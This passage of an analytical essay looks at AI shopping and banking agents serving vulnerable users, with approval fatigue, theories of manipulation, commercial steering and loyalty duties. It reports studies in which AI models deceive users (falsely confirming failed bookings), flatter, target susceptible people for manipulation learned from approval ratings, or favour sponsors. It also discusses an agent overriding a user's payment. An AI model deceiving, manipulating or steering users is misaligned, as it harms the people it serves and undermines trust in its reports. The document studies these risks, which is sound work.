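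Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might like. The money was also imaginary, and some people in the group with rules joined later, without random assignment. Even so, the result suggests that setting many actions to "ask me" protects users much less than it seems to.

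A better display may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with the wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, another 12 people found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

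People can also stop checking without noticing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found this in a small study of everyday AI use, so asking users whether they feel in control is unlikely to reveal the problem. Closer supervision has drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that agents supervised by people on manipulative websites avoided more traps than agents working alone, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental load rose.

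None of these studies recruited people because they were ill, bereaved or in debt. Their participants were mostly comfortable with technology and still missed many errors, so a d of 0.3 may well be too high for an exhausted person.

Questions that explain the consequences of saying yes can help a little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that many approval prompts show programmers a command without explaining its effect, and that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. "Accept the supplier's terms?" has the same fault, whereas "This ties you in until January 2028, and leaving early costs £75" gives the widow something to judge. The agent also shouldn't treat 20 quick approvals as a sign of growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue. If she answers every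 question within two seconds, the agent should ask fewer and better questions rather than give itself more authority.

### Supporting a decision or making it

If some people can't protect themselves by checking, the agent could protect them from their own choices. Disability law specialists have debated this kind of protection for years. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to help them exercise it. In *supported* decision-making, the person decides with whatever help they need. In *substitute* decision-making, someone else decides for them, traditionally based on what the decision-maker thinks is in their best interests.

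In 2014 the UN committee that oversees the convention said states should replace substitute decision-making altogether. It said that if nobody can establish what a person wants after serious efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. Some psychiatrists objected that this could leave people in severe crises without protection. The Mental Capacity Act still allows others to act in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity, though they must consider the person's wishes.

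If the agent explains the letter, offers the widow two tariffs and waits for her answer, it supports her decision. If the same agent infers from her late replies that she can't cope and chooses for her, it has made the decision itself, even if it picks the tariff she would have picked. Her records from her marriage may not show what she wants now, though providers may claim that years of data let an agent interpret a person's will better than any relative could.

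Capacity can also come and go. The Mental Capacity Act applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so someone might be able to choose a phone contract but not a mortgage, or be able to choose both one day and neither the next. A permanent "vulnerable" setting can't reflect this. If a decision can wait, the agent should wait until the person is better able to make it. Otherwise, it should prefer the option that is easiest to reverse. For example, if the widow can't face choosing before January, the agent should prefer a variable tariff that she can leave without a fee, even if a fixed one looks slightly cheaper.

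Carers can help, but their access needs limits too. Article 12 calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and for any restriction on a person to be as short as possible and subject to regular independent review. A daughter could receive an alert about an unusual payment without being able to make payments herself. Starling's Connected card, launched in 2020, also limits a carer's access by letting them spend from a separate pot of money without seeing the main account. A second person who approves large payments could raise d considerably, unless that person is the one taking the money.

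### Limits set in advance

People can also restrict their future selves. GamStop, Britain's national self-exclusion scheme, bars people who sign up from licensed gambling sites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel early. This is much stricter than Monzo's gambling block, which people can turn off after a two-day wait. GamStop protects better against a craving that lasts a week, but someone who signed up in a panic can't reverse the decision for months.

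People appear to want such limits in other areas of life. A survey published in 2021 by Tania Gergel and colleagues asked 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder about documents in which people ask in advance to be treated during a future episode, even if they refuse treatment at the time. About 82% endorsed the idea, many on the grounds that illness distorts their thinking. The survey was about psychiatric treatment, not shopping, and its respondents were volunteers.

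An agent could offer more precise limits than a bank's on-off switch. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder tells his agent in March to hold any purchase over £300 that he makes between midnight and 6 a.m., and to check with him again at noon. When he orders a £2,000 guitar at 3 a.m. one day in June, the agent holds the order and shows him his own instruction. At noon it asks him again, and he can buy the guitar if he still wants it. The agent doesn't have to diagnose him, because the limit depends only on the time and the price.

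A permission to spend should expire quickly, but a restriction on spending has to last longer than the impulse it is meant to stop, so the user shouldn't be able to lift it at once. The restriction should still have an end date, and the agent should ask about renewing it when the user is calm. Above all, the user must have freely chosen the restriction. If a provider turns it on by default, or a controlling partner dictates it, the agent is being paternalistic when it holds a payment.

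### Refusing an instruction

The hardest case is one where no limit was set in advance. Suppose the widow gets a call from someone claiming to work for her bank, and she tells her agent to send £4,000 to a "safe account". The agent recognises this as a common fraud.

The strongest argument for refusing is that the instruction isn't really hers, because it rests on a lie and she would withdraw it at once if she knew. Wrongly refusing is also less harmful than wrongly complying, because she can still send the money tomorrow but may never get it back from a fraudster. No one else may notice the fraud, because fraudsters often tell people to keep the payment secret. We already let human institutions intervene in this way. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

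Now suppose she wants to lend the £4,000 to her estranged brother. To the agent, this looks much the same, because a recently bereaved woman is sending a large sum to a new account and doesn't want to discuss it. The strongest case against refusing starts with her right to make this loan, even if it is foolish. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity. The agent's fraud detector would also wrongly flag many harmless payments. If she relies on the agent for all her banking, its refusal works as a veto, giving it far more power than a friend or an adviser has. A provider could also abuse that power. Companies that make it hard to cancel a subscription often say they are only making sure the customer has thought about it.

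The argument for stepping in supports a short delay much better than it supports a refusal. If a woman asks her agent to send her brother a large payment that can't be reversed, the agent could wait a few hours, tell her exactly why the payment looks suspicious, and give her the number on the back of her bank card. The delay gives her time to discover a fraud, and if her brother really does need the money, he gets it an evening late. If she still wants to send it, the agent should either do so or tell her plainly that it won't and explain how she can send it herself. It should never pretend to have sent the money. The bank can still make its own checks, and unlike the agent, it may know that the account she is paying has already received money from other victims.

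## When does help become manipulation?

It is easy to defend an agent that openly delays a suspicious payment and explains why. Most of an agent's influence is harder to see, because it comes from when the agent writes, how warm it sounds and how many options it shows. Help becomes manipulation when an agent changes what someone does by getting around their judgment instead of informing it. Most philosophers would accept something like that, but they disagree about what counts as getting around someone's judgment. Their definitions give different verdicts on things a well-meaning agent might do every day, such as these four from the widow's December:

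- A well-timed reminder: the agent knows that she answers messages in the morning, so it waits until nine o'clock to tell her that her tariff ends in ten days.
- A warm tone: the agent begins by saying how sorry it is and how hard this month must be. Users who get that opening accept its recommendations more often.
- A short list: the agent finds 40 tariffs and shows her two, because a table of 40 would send the letter back to the drawer.
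- Emotional pressure: she keeps putting off her claim for Bereavement Support Payment, and the deadline for the full amount is a week away. The agent writes, "He worked all those years so that you'd be looked after. Don't let him down now." She feels guilty and claims.

In each case the agent wants a good outcome for her and gets it.

### Four accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what had influenced them. Manipulators can do this by lying or by playing on someone's emotions. The definition fits the feeling people have, when they find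 out, that someone has played them. It also explains why open influence is less troubling, since a customer who knows that a salesman is flattering her can allow for it.

But some manipulation works even when its target can see it. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk also objects that on the hidden-influence view, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation if the customer spots it. Governments that accepted this view might train customers to be more alert instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues would call the spotted trick a failed attempt at manipulation, which partly answers the objection but doesn't account for Mike's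 tactic, which was plain to see and still succeeded.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On this definition, I manipulate you if I use some method to get you to do, think or feel something and don't care whether the method shows you any reasons for it. This can be true even if I care about you a great deal and know that excellent reasons exist. A parent who uses a game to get a small child into a coat could therefore be manipulating the child, and Klenk suspects that this is often fine. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because many manipulators plan carefully.

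The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Robert Noggle's 1996 account, in which manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello, for example, when he makes him jealous without cause.

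Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether an influence is manipulative. Noggle used the influencer's own standards, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this account "influencer-centered". If Mike tries to make Janice feel guilty and thinks she ought to feel guilty, the account implies that he isn't manipulating her, which is hard to accept. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover pressure such as nagging, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their own better judgment.

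All these accounts refer to what the manipulator intends or cares about, and it isn't clear that an AI system intends or cares about anything. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, instead describe four features that researchers could at least try to measure:

- incentive: whether influencing people in this way raises the system's score in training;
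- intent: whether the system behaves as though it were planning how its influence will serve some objective;
- covertness: how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change them;
- harm: whether the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

One possible test of intent is to change the situation so that a tactic stops working. If the system switches to another tactic that keeps its influence over the user, it seems to have been planning. However, researchers haven't agreed on a test, and harm is also hard to measure because someone has to decide which changes in a person are bad. Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four features into a single definition. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests ways around the problem of intent. A court could consider what the designers intended, what the product is for, or, as in a negligence case, what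 effects the designers could have foreseen.

### Where the verdicts differ

Here is how each account would probably judge the widow's agent:

| | Hidden influence | Careless influence | Faulty state of mind | Incentive, intent, covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | No | No, if the aim is to tell her about the deadline | No | No, because it does no harm |
| Warm tone | Yes, if it is meant to sway her without her noticing | Yes, if the provider chose it only because it sways people | Only if it is meant to make her trust the agent too much | Depends on whether the advice is good |
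| Short list | Yes, if it relies on her not knowing about the rest | No, if it is meant to make the reasons clearer | Yes, if it is meant to make her think there are only two | Depends on what the agent left out |
| Emotional pressure | No, if she can see it | Yes | Depends on whether guilt is fitting | No, if manipulation has to be covert or harmful |

The reminder isn't objectionable under any of the accounts, but small changes could make it so. If the agent sent it at eleven at night because she approves anything when she is tired, it would be exploiting a weakness. If the agent sent it six times a day, it would be nagging her, and she may have a reason for not acting, like the patient in Ding and colleagues' example who doesn't want the medicine.

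On Klenk's definition, whether the reminder is manipulative also depends on how the provider chose it. If the provider tried 50 versions on its users and kept the one that led to the most switches, that would be manipulation, even if the chosen version was word for word what a careful writer would have sent. This is because the provider would have accepted a message that told her nothing, so long as it worked as well. That seems harsh when the message is true and useful, but the danger is real, since "Last chance!" could easily lead to the most switches in the next round of testing.

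The warm tone is harder to judge. Sympathy gives her no reason to choose one tariff over another, but it may calm her enough to read about them. A provider could test this by showing volunteers good and deliberately poor recommendations in either a warm or a plain tone. If warmth helps people understand, those who see the warm version should accept more of the good recommendations but no more of the poor ones. If they accept more of both, they are responding to the warmth instead of judging the recommendations.

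The short list is the easiest to fix. The agent could say in one sentence what it left out and why, and offer to show the rest. That should satisfy all four accounts.

The accounts disagree most about emotional pressure. The widow can probably see how the message is meant to influence her, so on the hidden-influence view it isn't manipulation. Klenk would say it is, because the message plays on her guilt and doesn't mention the money or the deadline. On Noggle's account, we would have to know whether she ought to feel guilty, and by whose standards, which is a strange thing to ask about software. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person is aware of and doesn't accept is coercion, not manipulation, but "coercion" is an odd description of a message she is free to ignore.

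Leaving the widow thousands of pounds better off may not justify manipulating her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a friend manipulates a woman out of going back to an abusive partner. The friend may be right to do it, but an honest way would still have been better. The widow's agent can help her honestly by telling her how much she stands to lose and by what date, filling in the form so that she only has to check it, or arranging for an adviser to ring. It also has much less information about her marriage than her daughter does, and can't see her face when she reads the message.

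A designer doesn't have to decide which definition is correct. Barnhill has argued that in practical ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that makes people suspect manipulation, and then ask whether that feature is a problem. Klenk's definition is probably the most useful inside a company, because the company knows what it measured when it chose a message. If it measured only how many people said yes, it should test again to see whether they understood what they were agreeing to. The hidden-influence view suggests also checking whether the message would still work if the user knew why the agent had sent it. The nine o'clock reminder would pass this check, but the one at eleven at night probably wouldn't.

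### Warmth and misplaced trust

Warmth needs the most care of the four, because users like it and providers have an incentive to add more. *The dark side of AI anthropomorphism* (Hasan, Ojala and colleagues, 2025) argues that human-like features lead people to trust AI agents beyond their real abilities. People tend to treat a machine socially if it looks or behaves like a person, and may credit it with feelings. The framework draws on earlier research and 14 interviews from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Seven of the interviewees were consumers, aged 22 to 37. The paper therefore offers an explanation of how trust goes wrong, but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

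There is better evidence that warmth can make the advice itself worse. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, and were particularly likely to agree with a false belief when the user sounded sad. An agent trained this way would be least reliable when the widow was sad, which is when she would most want to trust it. Newer models may be warm without making these extra errors, but a provider should check.

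Making the agent cold would not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues point out that the same sympathetic sentence may console one user, trap another and strengthen a third user's delusion. Plain wording can do similar damage if users have unlimited access to the agent, and ignoring a user's distress can also cause harm. Xu and colleagues recommend fitting the warmth to the situation and monitoring how the relationship develops over many conversations. For an energy contract, a sentence of condolence followed by plain facts is probably right. The agent shouldn't sound hurt when she turns down its advice.

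### Assistants with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with 233 adults and three versions of an assistant based on GPT-4o. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget and had unnecessary features, and one that looked cheap but needed a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, then rated them again.

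One version of the assistant was designed to help. The second had a secret goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. After talking to either manipulative version, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of financial decisions. The paper gives two figures for the helpful version, 36% in the abstract and 28% in the results, so the difference was between 24 and 33 percentage points. In emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% with the manipulative versions and 13% with the helpful one. All these figures include people who moved from one harmful option to another.

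Giving the agent a list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people it swayed, so a provider wouldn't need a team of psychologists to do this kind of harm. The agent with the list tried to make people feel good much more than it tried to make them feel bad. In financial conversations, 30% of its replies tried to induce pleasure and only 2% used guilt. Auditors should therefore check for attempts to please users at least as closely as they check for threats.

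In financial decisions, 87% of participants whose assistant had only a secret goal found it helpful, as did 79% of those who used the third version. Without being asked, 13% of the first group and 29% of the second mentioned signs of ulterior motives. In emotional decisions, under 10% did.

People with lower self-esteem were more likely to move to a harmful financial option. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more also seemed more susceptible, though these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness to avoid distressing them. That was the right decision, but it means the experiment can't show how ill people would have responded.

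Open pressure can work too, even on people who resent it. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 1,200 goodbyes that users had sent to AI companion apps. About two in five got a reply that used guilt, fear of missing out or a similar tactic to keep the user talking. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This supports Klenk's point that influence can get around someone's judgment without being hidden.

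### Manipulation that nobody asked for

The researchers in the GPT-4o experiment told the assistants to manipulate people. A well-meaning provider should worry more about manipulation it never asked for, which *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* calls "unwitting". In 2023 Carroll and colleagues warned that training a model to win people's approval rewards any method of winning it, including manipulation, though they had only a theoretical argument at the time.

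In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and some of the models learned to deceive those users. For example, a booking assistant told users that their booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

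A calculation with invented scores shows why training can produce this. Suppose an honest reply gets an average rating of 0.5 from all users, while a manipulative reply gets 0.9 from the susceptible 2% and 0.1 from the rest, who notice the manipulation. A model that manipulates everyone averages about 0.12. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users averages 0.508, slightly more than an honest model, so training favors targeted manipulation. The provider would see almost no change in average ratings. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and filtering out bad replies. This helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

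A related problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. The model flattered users generally rather than targeting some for manipulation, but the same kind of incentive caused it. Similarly, Claude's users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. A provider that trains its agent on vulnerable users' ratings should expect this problem.

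Newer models still use manipulative tactics in tests. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, including 200 about consumer advice. In each scenario, the model received its main objective in a private instruction and talked for four turns with a simulated user who had a personality and some weaknesses. An AI judge scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10, for a maximum of 150. Consumer advice was among the three worst categories, with models averaging more than 26.5 points and using more than five tactics per conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models averaged over 30 across all scenarios. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so manipulation doesn't necessarily increase with ability.

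The models never flatly denied facts. They were much more likely to flatter the user or hold back effort or information. Fabrication and fake authority were rarer, but the simulated user's resistance fell most steeply where tactics like these appeared.

Because GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, these results don't establish how a person would respond. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested a model in conversations about finance, health and public policy with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When told to manipulate, the model did so and changed some people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how well they worked, so an agent with a low score on a benchmark like CogManip could still do more harm than one with a high score.

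### Would it work with real purchases?

Participants in the GPT-4o experiment had little reason to resist. They were playing the part of someone with a problem, choosing between unbranded products they would never own or pay for. Some may have gone along with the assistant to be polite, or guessed what the researchers were looking for. They also had to keep talking for ten turns, whereas a real shopper could have left, read reviews or asked a friend. The effect on real purchases would therefore probably be smaller.

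A 2026 study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested something closer to a real choice. Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro ran two experiments with 2,012 people, who each chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. 22% of people chose a sponsored book when a search page gave those books better placement, compared with 61% when a chatbot tried to persuade them. Most people didn't notice the promotion, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. But little is at stake in choosing a free book, and someone who ends up with a sponsored one may enjoy it.

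Older research without chatbots shows that people can also give in to manipulation when they think their own money is at stake. In a 2021 study, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz told American adults that they had been signed up for an identity-protection service that would charge them after a free trial. The share who kept the service was 11% when the screen made it easy to decline, 26% when the design was mildly manipulative, and 42% when it was aggressively manipulative. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version, which makes this one of the few experiments to find that manipulation works better on a disadvantaged group.

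Field evidence is more mixed. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook advertisements matched to people's personalities produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. But one of their campaigns reached about three million people and led to only 390 purchases. Critics said that Facebook's system had decided who saw which advertisement, so the groups being compared may have differed in other ways.

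A consumer-side agent may interact with someone for years, far longer than the second or two an advertisement holds their attention. The agent also has far more information about the user and can often make the purchase itself. Laboratory experiments may therefore understate the effect of manipulation on someone who has relied on the same agent through a bereavement. No long-term experiment has tested this, and one would be hard to run ethically because researchers can't manipulate bereaved people for a year to measure their financial losses.

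It is therefore reasonable to accept that AI systems can shift what people buy, but the sizes of the laboratory effects are very uncertain. Even much smaller effects would matter. If the real difference were 2.4 percentage points, a tenth of the smallest one in the GPT-4o experiment, and an agent handled one purchase for each of a million users, about 24,000 more people would move to a harmful option.

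## Whose interests does the agent serve?

An agent's influence over what people buy is worth money, which its provider can earn from the user, from sellers and advertisers, or through its own shop. Each source gives the provider a different reason to bias the advice. Steering carries the least risk for the provider when users rarely check the agent's work, and a system that learns from its own sales can learn to steer these users without anyone intending it. Consumer law in Britain and the EU already forbids much steering, but enforcement is harder because each user may get a different recommendation and never see the options the agent rejected.

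### How each source of income can bend advice

The two tariffs on the widow's shortlist cost £762 and £784 a year. Suppose the supplier of the more expensive one pays the agent provider a £40 commission for each new customer, and the other supplier pays nothing. If the widow takes the more expensive tariff on the agent's recommendation, the provider earns £40 and she pays £22 more over the year. The agent could defend its recommendation, because that tariff would be cheaper if her electricity use rose above about 2,740 kilowatt-hours a year.

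Something similar happened in the same market long before AI agents, when campaigners in 2014 accused several of Britain's largest energy comparison sites of hiding, by default, deals that paid them no commission. Commission can also be useful, because it lets a site charge users nothing and gives it a reason to negotiate exclusive offers.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, for American users on its free and cheapest plans, and said that they would not influence the answers. Even if a provider keeps such a promise, it earns more from advertising when people browse for longer. An agent that cancels a gym membership in the background gives the provider few chances to show advertisements.

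Subscriptions fit the user's interests better, but imperfectly. An agent at £5 a month costs £60 a year, nearly three times the difference between the widow's two tariffs. If the agent had nothing else to do for her, it ought to suggest that she cancel the subscription. A provider could take a share of the savings instead, but this rewards it for choosing a comparison that makes the savings look large. If the standard variable rate would have cost her £900, a 20% fee on the £138 she saved would be about £28, although a friend using a comparison site might have found her the same tariff for free.

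The conflict is sharpest when the provider also runs a shop. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses Amazon as its main example. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 it made this part of Alexa for Shopping, which uses a shopper's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy things.

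This gives shoppers more choice, but Amazon also has a reason to keep them in its app, collect data on what they buy from its competitors, and favour its advertising partners. According to the brief, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether profit margins and advertising affect the ranking. The brief doesn't show that the agent has steered anyone, but shoppers who suspect it has can't easily check with a rival agent, because Amazon blocks outside agents.

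### Do models side with the sponsor?

Many models, it seems, would steer people if a provider wanted them to. In 2026 Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested how models behave when a company's income from sponsored products conflicts with the user's interests. Most of the models put the company's interests first in several of the tests. In one, 83% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored option 94% of the time. The models' behaviour also varied with how well-off the user seemed to be.

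Those models are about a year old, and their successors may resist more. The tests also gave the models a company interest to serve, so the results mainly show that models obey whoever deploys them. In a 2025 experiment, Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues put shopping agents in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' prices, positions and labels. The agents were less likely to choose a product if it had a "sponsored" tag.

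These results suggest that models don't generally favor sponsored products but will often promote them when the deployer has a reason to want it. People are also easily persuaded by such promotion. In the e-book experiment, a persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored title. The instructions a provider gives its agent and the behavior it rewards in training therefore matter a great deal, and users can see neither.

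### Steering that nobody planned

Suppose a steered sale earns the provider £40. A user who notices leaves, which costs the provider £200 in future income. If p is the chance that the user notices, the provider's average gain from steering is:

£40 − (p × £200)

Steering therefore pays whenever p is below 20%. Now suppose the provider has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are too exhausted to check much:

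| | Attentive users | Exhausted users |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of noticing | 50% | 5% |
| Average gain from steering one user | −£60 | £30 |
| Total gain from steering the group | −£48,000 | £6,000 |

The provider would lose £42,000 by steering all its users, so a manager who tried this would soon stop. But it would earn £6,000 by steering only the exhausted users.

An agent can arrive at that second policy without any manager choosing it. Suppose the provider trains its agent to maximise income from each user over a year, and the agent tries slightly different recommendations on different people. More expensive tariffs will drive away users who open the comparison and ask about exit fees, but will make money from users who approve within seconds. The agent can learn this pattern without any record of bereavement or debt. An agent designed to serve users' interests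 would use much the same signals to decide which users to phone rather than write to.

Complaints wouldn't reveal much, because only about ten of the 200 exhausted users would notice and leave, and the rest might go on rating the service highly. Marcus Williams and colleagues found that training on users' approval can single out susceptible people in the same way.

The figures are invented, and they leave out damage to the provider's reputation. If a newspaper exposed the practice, the provider could lose far more than £200 for each person steered. In an ordinary shop, the risk to reputation protects people who never check prices, because more careful customers do. Personalised advice weakens that protection, because a journalist who tests the agent carefully will probably get the honest recommendation.

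A provider can reduce the risk by keeping commissions out of the information the agent sees and the score it learns from. But if the provider then tests ten versions of the agent and launches the one that brings in the most money, it may still select for steering.

### What disclosure can do

Regulators usually start by asking companies to reveal their conflicts of interest. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the CMA wants businesses that use an agent for price comparison to disclose how much of the market it covers, how it ranks results and its links with suppliers. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, thinks some EU rules on explaining rankings probably also apply to agents' recommendations. Busch, a German law professor, wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

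Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure works only for people with the time, attention and skill to use it. Those people also need an alternative they can switch to. In the noticing example, a label that raised the exhausted users' chance of noticing from 5% to 10% would still leave the provider £20 better off for each person it steered. The label in the e-book experiment made no significant difference.

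Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

Disclosure is more useful to professionals such as debt advisers and journalists, who could use a public list of commissions even if the widow never opens it. The provider should publish the amounts, because "we may receive a fee" could mean 50p or £40.

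### A duty of loyalty

Instead of warning users about a conflict, the law could forbid the provider to act on it. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy the agent, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They set out at least four obligations:

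- disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees;
- don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions.

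The second obligation would rule out choosing the widow's £784 tariff because it pays £40. The third covers more than most people would expect. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing, and under the brief the same would apply to a shopping company that collects intelligence from users' purchases. The fourth is the weakest protection for vulnerable users, because exhausted people tend to approve whatever they see.

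The proposal is also limited to agents with delegated authority, and to the tasks the user has delegated. It would start in sectors such as health and finance, where professionals already owe duties of this kind.

Some evidence suggests that such duties change behaviour. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would require brokers to act as fiduciaries, in the client's best interests, when they advised on retirement accounts. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that sales of expensive variable annuities, a retirement product that often paid brokers high commissions, then fell by 52%. A court struck the rule down in 2018. But brokers knew which products paid them more, while the provider of an AI agent may not know what the agent has learned. A duty of loyalty would therefore have to cover the effects of steering, whether or not the provider intended it.

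### The providers' objections

Providers can reasonably object to a broad version of this duty, because commission and advertising pay for free services, and the people who most need an agent are often the least able to afford one. A free agent that sometimes cost the widow £22 might leave her better off than a loyal one at £60 a year. Britain faced this trade-off when it banned commission on new investment advice at the end of 2012. A government review in 2016 concluded that advice mostly suited people with larger sums to invest.

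"Best interests" is also vague. A provider might fear a lawsuit whenever a cheaper option turned out to exist, and so ask the user to confirm every step or turn away people whose affairs look complicated. It might also decide that it knows the user's interests better than the user does. The company that trained the underlying model may not know what commissions another company's shopping app receives.

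Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that American companies that depend on targeted advertising can't be loyal to both their users and their shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that hospitals and financial firms already manage such conflicts.

These objections count against a general promise to do what is best for the user. They are much weaker against a rule that bars a provider from ranking options by what it earns from them. The provider could still take commission, as long as the ranking would be the same without it. The rule would also be easier to check, since an inspector could run the agent with the commissions removed and see whether the recommendation changed.

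### Independent agents, audits and the right to leave

Another remedy is for someone who doesn't run a shop to build the agent. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, writes that truly independent agents could be a counterweight to the big platforms and help people get past dark patterns (Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, wants agents of this kind.

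A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it still needs money. Consumer Reports earns commission on some of its links to retailers, and says it spends the income on its mission. An independent agent may also run on a model from a company that runs a shop or sells advertising. A charity or a council with public money would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would have to keep the service running after the first grant ended.

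Audits could catch steering that users miss. Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained actors to financial advisers in the Boston area, and reported in 2012 that advisers often pushed clients towards funds with higher fees, even clients who already held low-fee funds. The same method would be far cheaper with agents. An auditor could create 1,000 pretend customers with identical needs, and have half of them approve everything within seconds and the other half ask questions. The auditor could then compare how much more each group paid than it would have on the best available tariff.

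A gap would not be enough to show steering, because the agent might have inferred that quick approvers dislike filling in forms and ranked their tariffs accordingly. Finding no gap would not rule out steering either, since some steering may appear only after months of interaction with the same consumer, and a provider might recognise the test accounts and treat them differently.

The noticing example shows roughly how large the penalties would have to be. Steering an exhausted user earns the provider £30 on average. If auditors catch one steered sale in ten, each penalty has to be more than £300 to make steering unprofitable.

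Consumers' ability to leave also matters. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA warns that people may get stuck with one provider if they can't take their data, preferences and the agent's "memory" with them. The example assumed that everyone who noticed steering would leave. If only half of them left, because a new agent would know nothing about them, steering would be profitable with any consumer who had less than a 40% chance of noticing it.

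Portable memory would bring the threshold back to 20%. It would help attentive users most and do little for someone who notices 5% of the time. Changing agents is also the kind of chore the widow got an agent to avoid, and the file she would have to move contains information about her grief, debts and health.

### British law

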